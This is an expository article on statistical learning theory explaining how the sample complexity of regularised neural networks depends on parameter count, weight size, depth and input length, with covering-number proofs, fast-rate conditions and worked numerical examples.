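# Sample complexity of regularised neural networks: parameter count, weight size and input length

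## Empirical risk, regularisation and sample complexity

In statistical learning theory, sample complexity is the number of training examples a learning method needs before its predictions on new data are reliably close to the best it could achieve. In classical results for neural networks, sample complexity depends mainly on the number of adjustable weights, and often only logarithmically on the size of those weights and the length of each input.

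### Networks, loss and risk

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. In a feedforward network the neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes in the outputs of the layer before it. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, describe such a network as a parameterised class of functions, because once the layout is fixed, every setting of the weights and biases gives one function f. W denotes the number of weights and biases together. A network with 10 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 neurons and a single output has W = 11 × 100 + 101 = 1,201, while large language models have billions of weights and biases.

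A loss function scores a prediction against the correct answer. For classification it can be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one; for numerical targets the squared difference is common. Suppose the pairs (x, y) of inputs and answers come from some probability distribution that the learner does not know. The expected risk E(f) is the average loss of f over that whole distribution, and nobody can compute it. The learner does have n pairs drawn from the distribution, and the average loss over those pairs is the empirical risk:

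Eₙ(f) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the network in the class with the smallest Eₙ. Regularised ERM also controls the size of the weights, either by requiring the norm of the weight vector to be at most a weight radius R or by adding a penalty to the loss.

These results assume that the n examples are independent draws from the distribution on which the network will be used. Petersen and Zech illustrate this with a small database of coffees that people have tasted and rated. If the tasters never buy coffee under one euro, the data contain nothing about cheap coffee, and a network may rate it absurdly. This adds little to the expected risk as long as the same people go on avoiding cheap coffee, because the expected risk weights each input by how often it occurs. A guarantee of this kind therefore holds for any distribution, but no longer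 applies if the distribution changes. Petersen and Zech concede that independence typically fails in practice, since taste and the local shop's stock both influence which coffees enter the database.

Excess risk is the expected risk of the chosen network minus that of the best network in the class. Sample complexity is the number n of independent examples that suffices for an excess risk of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small failure probability fixed in advance. The definition must allow for failure because a random sample can always be highly unrepresentative.

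### One fixed network and a chosen one

Take a single network f whose weights somebody wrote down before seeing any data. Its losses on the n examples are independent random numbers with mean E(f), so their average settles near E(f) as n grows. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives the rate. For losses between 0 and 1,

P( |Eₙ(f) − E(f)| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.02, the right-hand side is about 0.0007, so the training loss of this one network is almost certainly within 0.02 of its expected loss.

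That reasoning fails once the weights depend on the same examples. ERM selects a network for its low training loss, which a network can have because it captures something real or because it happens to match these n examples. In the extreme case, a large network reproduces every training answer and is wrong nearly everywhere else, with Eₙ(f) = 0 and E(f) close to 1. Hoeffding's inequality still implies that a fresh random sample would almost never match that network so well, but it does not apply to the training sample, because the learner fitted the network to it.

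The effect appears even without any fitting. If 100 networks answer no better than independent coin flips and are scored on 100 examples, each has an expected error of 50 per cent, but the best of them will typically have a training error of about 37 per cent. That figure is the network's correct error rate on those examples, but it underestimates its expected error because the learner chose the network for its low training error.

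The remedy is to demand that training loss and expected loss be close for every candidate at once. *Generalization*, a chapter of lecture notes from 2024, works this out for almost the same case, a learner who takes 100 randomly initialised networks and simply keeps the one that fits best. The chance that at least one of them has a misleading training loss is at most the sum of the individual chances. In the example with n = 10,000 and ε = 0.02, that raises the failure probability from 0.0007 to at most 0.07. For a finite class H with |H| members, the same sum gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all f in H together,

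|Eₙ(f) − E(f)| ≤ √( (ln |H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.014 for one network and 0.020 for a hundred. The hundredfold increase in candidates widens the margin by only about half because the margin depends on the size of the class through its logarithm. Networks with real-valued weights form an infinite class, so the formula gives no useful bound for them directly. The usual solution is to replace the class with a finite set of representatives. The covering number is the minimum size of such a set.

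### From uniform convergence to excess risk

The property just described has the name uniform convergence: |Eₙ(f) − E(f)| ≤ ε for every f in the class simultaneously. It yields a guarantee for ERM in one line. Let f̂ be the network that ERM returns and f* the network in the class with the smallest expected risk. Then

E(f̂) ≤ Eₙ(f̂) + ε ≤ Eₙ(f*) + ε ≤ E(f*) + 2ε

The middle inequality holds because f̂ minimises the training loss, so its loss is no larger than that of f*. The two outer ones switch between expected and empirical risk, each adding at most ε, so the excess risk is at most 2ε. Only the switch for f̂ needs a uniform bound. Since f* does not depend on the data, Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed network is enough there. With a hard limit on the weights, the same proof applies to the smaller class of networks that satisfy the limit.

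Getting excess risk down to ε therefore takes uniform convergence within ε/2. Put into the formula for finite classes, this gives a sample complexity of at most

n = 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / ε²

Halving ε quadruples n, whereas making failure a hundred times less likely only adds a constant to the logarithm. Uniform convergence is a sufficient but demanding condition, because it constrains every network in the class, including poor ones that training would never return. An analysis restricted to the networks that training produces could in principle need fewer examples.

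### Approximation, estimation and optimisation

ERM can find a network with small excess risk that still predicts poorly, because excess risk is measured relative to the best function in the class, which may itself be a poor predictor. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007) instead measures risk relative to the best predictor of any kind, whether or not a network in the class can represent it, and splits the difference into three parts.

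Approximation error is the gap between that ideal predictor and f*, the best network available. Estimation error is the gap between f* and the exact minimiser of the training loss, which arises because n is finite. Optimisation error is the further loss from a training algorithm that stops short of the exact minimiser. Much of the literature calls the sum of all three the excess risk. The definition above measures excess risk from f*, so it includes only estimation and optimisation error. A larger class of networks has a smaller approximation error and usually a larger estimation error, which is the trade-off between underfitting and overfitting.

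Most theorems about sample complexity concern estimation error and assume that optimisation succeeds. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states that the classical analysis sets optimisation error to zero. The usual analysis based on weight norms does the same. This is a strong assumption for a real training run, because the training loss of a deep network is not a convex function of the weights and gradient descent has no general guarantee of reaching the minimum. Some proofs handle approximation, estimation and optimisation error together, but only for special designs. The ones Jiao and colleagues present concern many small networks in parallel, trained by a form of gradient descent that keeps the weights inside a prescribed set.

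If training stops at a network whose empirical risk exceeds the minimum by ρ, the same chain of inequalities shows that the excess risk is at most 2ε + ρ. The losses above are non-negative, so a training loss near zero implies that ρ is also near zero, whatever the algorithm. A training loss that stays high does not by itself show whether the class is too limited to fit the data or the algorithm has failed.

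Bottou and Bousquet also distinguish problems where examples are scarce from problems where computing time is scarce. When examples are scarce, the learner has time to minimise the training loss almost exactly, and the theory of ERM applies. When time is scarce, stopping early and using the time saved to process more examples can give a lower expected risk. For models linear in their weights with convex losses, they calculate that stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example, is poor at minimising training loss but is one of the best learners. Sample complexity in the ERM sense concerns the first kind of problem, and describes what the data permit a learner with unlimited computing power to achieve.

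### The number of examples and the size of one example

When the inputs are texts, images or time series, the number of independent examples, n, is easy to confuse with the input length, T. The input length is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words), pixels or time steps in a single example. A collection of 10,000 documents with 1,000 tokens each has n = 10,000 and T = 1,000. Using its total of ten million tokens as n would make the margins above about 32 times too small, because they shrink as 1/√n.

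Hoeffding's inequality requires independent samples, so it cannot be applied with each token counted as a sample. Tokens in the same document depend on one another, often heavily. A document that repeats one sentence fifty times has fifty times as many tokens as the sentence alone but provides almost no additional evidence.

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) treated each whole document in OpenWebText, a corpus of more than nine billion tokens, as one example. The loss on a document is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it, divided by its length, so a long document counts for no more than a short one. They also considered cutting the corpus into chunks as long as the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. A learner can sample these chunks independently too, but only from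 a fixed, finite set of text, so the guarantee then applies to that set instead of the process that generated it.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) uses the number of tokens as the sample size, which makes the margin far smaller. Its bound relies on Azuma's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's for sequences in which each term may depend on the earlier ones. The bound applies only to the expected loss on contexts that occurred in the training text, with a fresh draw of the next token after each. The number of documents is therefore still the relevant n for how a network will do on new documents.

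The same convention holds when every input position has its own target. Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?*, study tasks with T inputs and T outputs per sequence. They average the loss over the T positions and let n be the number of sequences.

### Why W might matter and T might not

A rough count gives one reason to expect n to grow with W. Computers store each weight in a fixed number of bits, so a network's class is finite. At 16 bits each, the 1,201 parameters of the small network above have 2^(16 × 1,201) possible settings, and ln |H| is about 13,300. For ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of 1 per cent, the formula for finite classes gives n ≈ 2.7 million, or more than 2,000 examples per parameter. This is a crude worst-case estimate of how many examples suffice, and the network may need fewer. The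 number of possible networks is exponential in W, so its logarithm, and therefore n, is proportional to W.

T does not appear in that count, but it can affect the count indirectly, depending first on the architecture. In a fully connected first layer, every input number has its own weight for each neuron, so W rises in proportion to T. Other architectures share weights, applying the same parameters at every position. These include transformers, the networks behind current language models, and recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. Their W can be the same for an input of ten tokens and one of ten thousand.

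Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues showed that the difference can be large on a task where the output at each position depends on a few tokens, whose positions the input specifies. For a one-layer transformer with enough capacity to look up those tokens, they proved an upper bound on n in which T appears only in logarithms. Feedforward networks with a fully connected first layer, trained with weight regularisation, need at least about T·d examples even on a simplified version of the task, where d is the number of values that encode each token. This lower bound holds for any width and, in their phrase, "even with infinite compute".

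Weight sharing cannot be the whole explanation, though. Weights are continuous, so the count above applies only after rounding them, and how finely they must be rounded depends on how sensitive the output is to small changes in them. A shared weight acts at all T positions, so the effects of a small change to it might add up, or even compound from one step to the next. This leaves the question of why n might still need to grow with W but hardly with T.

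## From parameter count to a sample complexity bound

Rounding each weight to 16 bits made the class of networks finite, and the logarithm of its size grew in proportion to W. The proof of the classical bound for real-valued weights also rounds them, but only as finely as the output requires. W then multiplies a logarithm that contains everything else, including the size of the weights.

### Counting bits

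With b bits per weight, the same count gives ln |H| ≤ bW · ln 2. Metakalard, Lauer and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Quantized Dynamical Models*, combined this count with Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, the sum of failure chances used above for 100 networks. For a loss between 0 and M they proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network f in the class satisfies

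E(f) ≤ Eₙ(f) + M · √( (bW ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n )

The product bW is the number of bits needed to store the network, whether they encode fixed-point or floating-point numbers. The last line of the proof drops a factor of 2 that Hoeffding's inequality allows under the root, so the margin is about 1.4 times wider than necessary.

Storing the 1,201 weights of the earlier example in 32 bits instead of 16 doubles ln |H| from about 13,300 to 26,600. This doubles the estimate of n, although the extra digits hardly change any prediction. A better method than counting bits would treat two networks as one whenever their outputs nearly agree.

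### Covering the weights

The covering number is the smallest number of functions needed so that every network in the class is within ε of at least one of them on every allowed input. Its logarithm, the metric entropy, will replace ln |H|.

The number of functions such a set needs is hard to find directly, because networks with the same layout form a complicated family. The weights are easier to handle, since those with norm at most R form an ordinary ball in W dimensions. The usual proof therefore covers this ball with a finite set of weight vectors, then converts that into a cover of the functions.

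To cover the ball to within a distance η, choose weight vectors inside it one after another, each more than η away from all the earlier ones, until no further vector fits. Every vector in the ball is then within η of a chosen one, because otherwise there would still be room for it. Now draw a small ball of radius η/2 around each chosen vector. The small balls do not overlap, and all of them lie inside a ball of radius R + η/2. The volume of a ball in W dimensions is proportional to the W-th power of its radius, so if there are N small balls,

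N · (η/2)^W ≤ (R + η/2)^W, and therefore N ≤ (1 + 2R/η)^W

The parameter count W enters the bound as an exponent because it is the dimension of the space, while the weight radius R appears only in the base. Petersen and Zech use a cube in place of the ball. If every weight lies between −β and β, a regular grid of ⌈β/η⌉^W points always contains one that is within η of the network's weights in every coordinate, so the exponent is again W.

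To carry the cover over to functions, one needs to know how far the output can move when the weights move. The parameter sensitivity Λ is the largest change in the output, over all allowed inputs, per unit change in the weight vector:

|f_w(x) − f_w′(x)| ≤ Λ · ‖w − w′‖

If two weight vectors are at most ε/Λ apart, the two networks differ by at most ε on every allowed input. Setting η = ε/Λ therefore turns the cover of the ball into a cover of the class, and

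metric entropy ≤ W · ln(1 + 2RΛ/ε)

R, Λ and 1/ε all appear inside the logarithm. The bound requires R and Λ to be finite, so the weights must be bounded and, for most networks, the inputs must be too.

### How sensitive a network is to its weights

For a network with one hidden layer, a few lines suffice to find Λ. Take the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the others unchanged. Write U for the matrix of hidden weights, a for the vector of output weights and σ for ReLU, so that f(x) = a · σ(Ux). Adding an input that always equals 1 would take care of the biases. Suppose that the norm of every input is at most B and the norm of all the weights together is at most R. For a second network with weights a′ and U′,

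f(x) − f′(x) = (a − a′) · σ(Ux) + a′ · (σ(Ux) − σ(U′x))

In the first term, σ(Ux) has norm at most RB because ReLU never makes a vector longer. In the second, a′ has norm at most R, and the bracket has norm at most ‖U − U′‖ · B because ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. The difference is therefore at most RB · (‖a − a′‖ + ‖U − U′‖), which is at most √2 · RB times the distance between the two full weight vectors, so Λ ≤ √2 · RB.

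A network with 50 inputs, each between −10 and 10, and 196 hidden neurons without biases has 196 × 51 = 9,996 weights, or about W = 10,000. The input norm is at most about 71, so with a weight radius of R = 10 we can take Λ = 1,000. At accuracy ε = 0.1, the metric entropy is at most 10,000 · ln(200,001), or about 122,000. If the inputs were a thousand times larger, Λ would be a million and this bound would rise by about 69,000, or 57 per cent. Doubling W instead would add 122,000.

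The same calculation shows how many bits of each weight matter. An entropy of 12.2 nats per weight is 17.6 bits, so a count based on 32-bit storage is nearly twice as large as necessary for this network at this accuracy.

Deep networks are more sensitive, because a small change in an early layer passes through all the later ones. Suppose that the weight matrix in each of L layers has norm at most s. The signal that arrives at layer i has norm at most B · s^(i−1). A change of size Δ in that layer's matrix therefore alters the signal by at most Δ · B · s^(i−1), and the remaining layers can stretch the alteration by s^(L−i). The effect on the output is at most Δ · B · s^(L−1), whichever layer changes. Replacing the layers one at a time and adding up the effects gives

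Λ ≤ √L · B · s^(L−1)

For L = 2 this is the bound just derived, with s in place of R. For larger L the sensitivity can grow exponentially with depth, so ln Λ is roughly L · ln s and the metric entropy is of order W · L · ln s. With 100 layers, s = 10, and the same inputs and W = 10,000 as before, the entropy at accuracy 0.1 is about 2.4 million, twenty times the entropy for two layers. For such networks it is misleading to say that the bound depends only logarithmically on the size of the weights, because the logarithm is multiplied by L.

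Petersen and Zech obtain the same form from limits on individual weights. If each weight lies between −β and β and no layer is wider than m, the entropy of a ReLU network is at most W · ln⌈W/ε⌉ + L · W · ln⌈2βm⌉. The width appears because an m × m matrix with entries in this range can stretch a vector by a factor of up to βm. With β = 1 and m = 100, each layer adds about 5.3W to the bound.

### Whether the depth factor is real

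An upper bound on the covering number might contain the factor L only because the proof is wasteful. Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, settled this for fully connected ReLU networks by proving a lower bound of the same form. For networks with L layers of width m and weights between −β and β, where W is roughly m²L and β is at least 1, the metric entropy lies between two constant multiples of

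m² L · log( (m+1)^L · β^L / ε )

The lower bound holds when m and L are both at least 60. The constant is 30 in the upper bound and about 1/92,000,000 in the lower bound. Ou and Bölcskei chose these constants for convenience and state that they could be improved. The result establishes how the entropy grows with width, depth and weight size, but with these constants it gives little idea of its actual value.

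The proof of the lower bound counts the distinguishable piecewise linear curves that ReLU networks of this size can represent. The networks can produce any such curve with on the order of m²L corners and independently chosen corner heights, provided the heights are small. The remaining layers then magnify the curve by a factor that grows exponentially with L, which makes exponentially more heights distinguishable at each corner. The logarithm of the number of distinguishable curves is the number of corners times the logarithm of the number of distinguishable heights, and this last logarithm contributes the extra factor of L.

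Enormous outputs are of little interest when the loss is bounded, but another result of Ou and Bölcskei implies that the factor would remain even if the outputs were confined to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1. A network of fixed width with L layers and weights no larger than 1 can come within a constant times 1/L² of every function on the interval from 0 to 1 that stays between −1 and 1 and has slope at most 1. The metric entropy of that family at accuracy ε is of order 1/ε. A class of networks that approximates all of these functions to within 1/L² must therefore have an entropy of order L² at that accuracy, which is of order W · L because W is of order L at fixed width.

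This matters when the size of the network grows with the data. To estimate a function of the kind just described from n noisy observations, Ou and Bölcskei let the depth grow as n^(1/6) at fixed width and proved that ERM has an expected squared error of order n^(−2/3), the best possible rate. An earlier analysis, which used VC dimension and allowed unlimited weights, had an extra factor of (log n)⁶. In the new result, the number of parameters grows as n^(1/6), but the metric entropy grows as n^(1/3), and the rate is the entropy divided by n.

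Their analysis of rounded weights connects covers with bit counts. If each weight has a fixed number of binary digits, the entropy is of order W times the smaller of the number of digits and the logarithm in the formula above, with β replaced by the largest weight that the format can express. At coarse accuracy, the logarithm is smaller, and rounded networks have entropy of the same order as networks with real weights. At fine accuracy, the number of digits is smaller, and the estimate no longer depends on ε. Extra digits therefore raise the entropy only until they become too fine to affect the output at accuracy ε.

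### From metric entropy to the number of examples

Assume that the n examples are independent, that the loss lies between 0 and 1, and that it never changes by more than the prediction does. Take a cover of the class at some radius γ. For any network f, let g be the member of the cover closest to it. Then

|E(f) − Eₙ(f)| ≤ |E(f) − E(g)| + |E(g) − Eₙ(g)| + |Eₙ(g) − Eₙ(f)|

The first and last terms are at most γ each, because f and g differ by at most γ on every input and the loss cannot magnify the difference. The middle term concerns only the finitely many members of the cover, so the formula for finite classes applies to it. With probability at least 1 − δ, all networks in the class satisfy

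|E(f) − Eₙ(f)| ≤ √( (W · ln(1 + 2RΛ/γ) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ) + 2γ

The radius γ is free. A smaller one reduces the last term and enlarges the logarithm, and γ = 1/√n is a convenient choice that makes the last term negligible. The result is the slow rate: the excess risk of ERM is at most of order √(W · ln(RΛ√n) / n). Turned round, the sample complexity for excess risk ε is about

n ≈ 2W · ln(1 + 2RΛ√n) / ε²

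The n inside the logarithm barely affects the solution. For the network with W = 10,000, R = 10 and Λ = 1,000, and a failure probability of 1 per cent, the full formula gives the following numbers of examples.

| Case | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|
| Excess risk 0.1 | 38 million |
| Excess risk 0.1, Λ a thousand times larger | 52 million |
| Excess risk 0.1, W doubled | 77 million |
| Excess risk 0.05 | 157 million |

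The first row amounts to 3,800 examples per weight, partly because the slow rate divides by ε².

The proof is much simpler than most alternatives because the members of the cover must approximate the networks on every allowed input, not only on those in the sample. The cover therefore does not depend on the data, and its size at a given radius does not depend on n. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to each member, just as it did to a network with weights fixed in advance. The sample size enters the logarithm only because the proof chose a radius that shrinks with n.

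A cover that matches the networks only on the n sampled inputs can be smaller than a cover for all inputs, and bounds based on weight norms often use such covers. But the cover's members depend on the sample, so the proof needs a further argument before it can use Hoeffding's inequality, and the cover's size may grow with n. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, point out that such a cover is also not enough for adversarial training, where the loss takes the worst case over small changes to each input, because two networks that agree at the sampled inputs may differ at nearby ones. A cover for all inputs still works in that setting.

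### Faster rates

The margin in a uniform bound cannot shrink faster than 1/√n, a limit noted in *Deep learning* (2021), because even one fixed network's average loss generally fluctuates on that scale. The excess risk of ERM can still fall faster. ERM compares networks on the same examples, so only fluctuations in the difference between their losses can make it choose a worse one. When two networks make nearly the same predictions, their losses are nearly equal and the difference fluctuates very little.

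The easiest case is classification where some network in a finite class makes no errors at all. A network whose expected error exceeds ε labels all n examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). By the union bound, the chance that any such network fits the whole sample is at most |H| · e^(−εn). ERM therefore reaches an error of at most ε with

n = ln(|H|/δ) / ε

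For the network with 1,201 weights of 16 bits, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 1 per cent, this gives about 133,000 examples instead of 2.7 million. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) applies the formula to networks whose W weights take Q values each, so that |H| = Q^W. The paper uses the result only as a baseline. It derives much smaller sample complexities for typical larger networks that fit the data when the labels come from a narrow network.

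Most problems have noisy answers that no network fits perfectly. For such problems, the usual condition for a fast rate is that the variance of the difference between the loss of f and the loss of f*, the best network in the class, is at most a constant v times the excess risk of f. Bartlett and Mendelson named this the Bernstein condition in 2006 and showed that it is enough for fast rates with bounded losses. *Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015) builds on this result. The following argument is based on a short derivation in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026). Let x be the excess risk of the network that ERM returns, K the metric entropy and σ² the variance of the loss difference. Then x is at most of order σ · √(K/n), which is the slow rate if σ is a constant. If σ² ≤ v · x, then x is at most of order √(v · x · K/n), and dividing both sides by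 √x and squaring shows that x is at most of order v · K/n. With K of order W · ln n, the excess risk is therefore at most of order W · ln(n)/n.

Intermediate rates arise when the variance is at most a constant times the excess risk raised to a power q between 0 and 1. The excess risk of ERM over a finite class is then of order (ln |H| / n)^(1/(2−q)), a result that *Fast rates with high probability in exp-concave statistical learning* (2016) describes as well known. Setting q = 0 gives the slow rate, and the condition then always holds if the loss is bounded. Setting q = 1 gives the fast rate. *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions* (2016) extends these rates to infinite classes, replacing |H| with the covering number.

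Whether the Bernstein condition holds depends on the loss and the class. It holds with v = 4 for the squared loss when predictions and answers lie between 0 and 1 and f* gives the true average answer for every input. The difference between the losses of f and f* is then (f − f*) · (f + f* − 2y), and the second factor is at most 2 in absolute value. The variance of this difference is therefore at most four times the average of (f − f*)², which equals the excess risk because the noise in y cancels on average.

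*PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021) gives the bounded squared loss and the logistic loss as standard examples. The cancellation, however, used the assumption that f* is the true average. Without it, the argument still works for a convex class, one that contains every weighted average of its members, but the networks of a fixed layout do not form such a class. If none of them represents the true average, the fast rate may fail, leaving only the slow rate.

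Deng and colleagues give a version with explicit constants, which bounds the excess risk on average over training samples. For the squared loss with v = 4 and the entropy of the network with 10,000 weights, the fast rate requires 26 million examples for an excess risk of 0.1, modestly fewer than the 38 million required by the slow rate. For an excess risk of 0.01, the fast rate requires about 280 million examples and the slow rate about 4.3 billion.

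A low training loss can also give a nearly fast rate. A second bound by Metakalard and colleagues multiplies the 1/√n part of the margin by the square root of the training loss, so a network that fits its data perfectly has only the part that shrinks as 1/n. They tested the bound on a model with a single 32-bit parameter, fitted to 200,000 successive steps of a simulated time series with the squared loss capped at 36. Because successive steps depend on one another, the bound uses only every seventeenth step, or 11,764 steps. The margin was 0.63, compared with 3.31 for their slow-rate bound, and the training loss was 0.98. Even with only one parameter to learn, the slow-rate margin was more than three times the training loss, in large part because the margin scales with the cap of 36, which the actual losses seldom approached.

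### Whether W is the right count

Different weights can produce the same function, so W may overstate how many ways a network can vary. The simplest case is a network with many zero weights. Ou and Bölcskei showed that if at most s weights are nonzero, the metric entropy is at most of order s times the same logarithm as before, even if the learner can choose which weights are nonzero. Their lower bound has the same factor of s, but its logarithm can be somewhat smaller.

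Fully connected networks also contain duplicates, because swapping two hidden neurons, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged. A layer of m neurons therefore has m! equivalent orderings. Shen (2023), in *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence*, used this to shrink the cover. Parameters with biases in descending order still represent every function in the class but occupy only 1/m! of the volume. This divides the bound on the covering number by m!, which is about 4 × 10²¹⁵ for 128 neurons. The exponent of the cover remains W, however, and the bound on the metric entropy falls by only ln(m!). For the network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and W = 1,201, that is about 364 out of many thousands.

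ReLU networks also have a continuous redundancy. Multiplying all of a hidden neuron's incoming weights and its bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the output unchanged, because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z). Each hidden neuron therefore has one direction in weight space along which the output stays the same. Deng and colleagues used this to reduce the exponent, proving that the covering number is at most of order (1/ε)^(W−k), where k is the number of hidden neurons that can be rescaled independently. The factorial saving applies in addition to this.

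Deng and colleagues prove their upper bound by moving each set of weights along its free directions until it reaches the boundary of the allowed region, which leaves only faces of dimension W − k to cover. For the lower bound, they find a point at which W − k directions in weight space change the output independently, and pack a small cube around it with networks that differ by more than ε. The two bounds have the same exponent, so for a fixed layout the metric entropy grows as (W − k) · ln(1/ε) when ε shrinks, and the leading factor is exact. Ou and Bölcskei's result has a large constant in the leading factor, but it tracks how the entropy depends on width and depth, which Deng and colleagues' lower bound leaves in an unspecified constant.

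They also asked whether other symmetries might reduce the count further. They proved that reordering and rescaling neurons are the only smooth transformations of the whole weight space that preserve the function, where "smooth" has a technical meaning slightly broader than having a convergent Taylor series. Particular networks can have additional redundancy. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the function. These cases are too special to lower the exponent for the class as a whole.

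A numerical check agreed with the theory. For nine small fully connected, convolutional and residual architectures, Deng and colleagues computed how many independent ways the output can change as the weights vary slightly. With ReLU the number was W − k in every run, for instance 2,705 for a fully connected network with 2,817 parameters. With an activation function that is flat below −1 and above 1, rescaling changes the output, and the number was the full 2,817 when the signals crossed both thresholds. The number falls less in residual networks, which add a block's input to its output, because the addition ties the scales of successive blocks together. In the largest one it fell by 36 out of 4,173.

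The relative size of the correction is the number of rescalable neurons divided by the number of weights, so it is large only if each neuron has few incoming weights. With 10 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, the exponent falls from 1,201 to 1,101 (8 per cent). With one input and one hidden layer, it falls by about a third. In a deep fully connected network of constant width m, it falls by a fraction of about 1/(m + 1), or 0.1 per cent at a width of 1,000. For wide networks, W is therefore very nearly the right exponent, and these symmetries cannot explain why networks with far more weights than examples sometimes generalise.

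A small cover is sufficient for learning but not necessary, so a sharp covering number does not by itself show that n has to grow with W. Deng and colleagues show this separately for regression, where the answers are the output of some network in the class plus Gaussian noise of variance τ². For a fixed layout and large n, every learning method, including ERM, has a worst-case excess risk of at least about τ² · (W − k)/n. Their upper bound for least-squares fitting matches this up to a constant and a factor of ln n. For the network with 1,201 parameters and noise of variance 1, the lower bound suggests that an excess risk of 0.1 takes at least 11,000 examples, or roughly nine per parameter.

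The reason is that, with enough data, the learner has already located the right region of weight space. Within a small region, a network behaves like a linear model with W − k coefficients, and the data must determine each of them. This argument applies only when n is large compared with the number of coefficients, and it concerns the least favourable weights in the class. It therefore proves that a general guarantee must grow with W, but leaves open the cases where there are fewer examples than parameters or the target is simpler than the worst case.

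## What regularisation contributes to the bound

The entropy bound W · ln(1 + 2RΛ/ε) is finite only if the weights are limited to some radius R. In practice, people usually penalise the size of the weights rather than impose a hard limit, and the penalty implies a value of R. Because R is inside the logarithm, even a very weak penalty is enough for the bound.

### Three forms of regularised ERM

Let w be the vector of all W weights, and write Eₙ(w) and E(w) for the training loss and expected loss of the network with those weights. Constrained ERM minimises Eₙ(w) over all w with ‖w‖ ≤ R. Penalised ERM minimises

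Eₙ(w) + λ‖w‖²

over all w, for some fixed λ > 0. With plain gradient descent this is the same as weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a constant fraction at each step. Minimum-norm ERM considers all w whose training loss is within ρ of the lowest possible value and picks the one with the smallest norm. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues use the constrained form for their upper bounds and the minimum-norm form for a lower bound.

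Every penalised solution also solves the constrained and minimum-norm problems. Suppose penalised ERM returns ŵ, with norm r. No vector of norm at most r has a lower training loss, because its penalised loss would then be lower too. So ŵ solves the constrained problem with R = r. For the same reason, no vector of smaller norm fits the data as well, so ŵ also solves the minimum-norm problem for a suitable ρ.

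The converse can fail for deep networks. One example is a ReLU network with four layers of one weight each, trained with the squared loss on a single example with input 1 and target 1. If the squared norm of the weights may be at most s, the largest possible output is s²/16, so the constrained solution's output rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as s goes from 0 to 4. The penalised solution has all its weights at zero for λ above about 0.27, and just below that value its output jumps to 2/3. No λ gives an output in between, because the lowest achievable training loss is not a convex function of s. This does not affect a sample complexity bound, since the proof requires only that the solution lie in a known ball.

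### The radius that a penalty implies

To find such a ball, compare ŵ with the network whose weights are all zero. Its penalty is zero, and ŵ has the lowest penalised loss of all, so

λ‖ŵ‖² ≤ Eₙ(ŵ) + λ‖ŵ‖² ≤ Eₙ(0), and therefore ‖ŵ‖² ≤ Eₙ(0)/λ

If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the radius is at most 1/√λ. Because 1/√λ does not depend on the data, uniform convergence over the ball applies to ŵ. With λ = 1/n the radius is √n, which adds ½ ln n to the logarithm for each parameter, or about 7 when n is a million.

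That counts only the direct effect of R, but the parameter sensitivity Λ also grows with the weights. For one hidden layer, Λ is proportional to R, so the two effects together add ln n per parameter. For L layers they add about (L/2) · ln n per parameter, so the choice of λ can change the bound considerably in a network with a hundred layers.

### An oracle inequality

A penalty also biases the learner towards small weights, and the guarantee has to include the cost. Let μ be the margin of uniform convergence over the ball of radius 1/√λ, and let w̃ be any fixed reference network in that ball. Then

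E(ŵ) ≤ Eₙ(ŵ) + μ ≤ Eₙ(w̃) + λ‖w̃‖² + μ ≤ E(w̃) + λ‖w̃‖² + 2μ

The middle step holds because ŵ minimises the penalised loss. If w̃ lies outside the ball, λ‖w̃‖² exceeds 1 and the inequality still holds, because no loss is larger than 1. The inequality therefore holds for every reference network, including the one that makes the right-hand side smallest. Identifying that network would require knowing the data distribution, which is why statisticians call this an oracle inequality. Subtracting the risk of the ideal predictor from both sides leaves the approximation error of the reference network, the penalty on it, and an estimation error of 2μ on the right.

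The penalty term grows in proportion to λ, whereas reducing λ raises μ only through a logarithm. For the earlier network with one hidden layer, W = 10,000 and inputs of norm at most 71, the table gives the number of examples that suffice for an excess risk of 0.1 relative to the best network of norm at most 10, with a failure probability of 1 per cent.

| Regularisation | Implied radius | Examples |
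|---|---|---|
| Hard limit R = 10 | 10 | 38 million |
| λ = 1/n | 8,100 | 65 million |
| λ = 1/n² | 104 million | 104 million |
| λ = 1/n, W doubled | 11,600 | 135 million |

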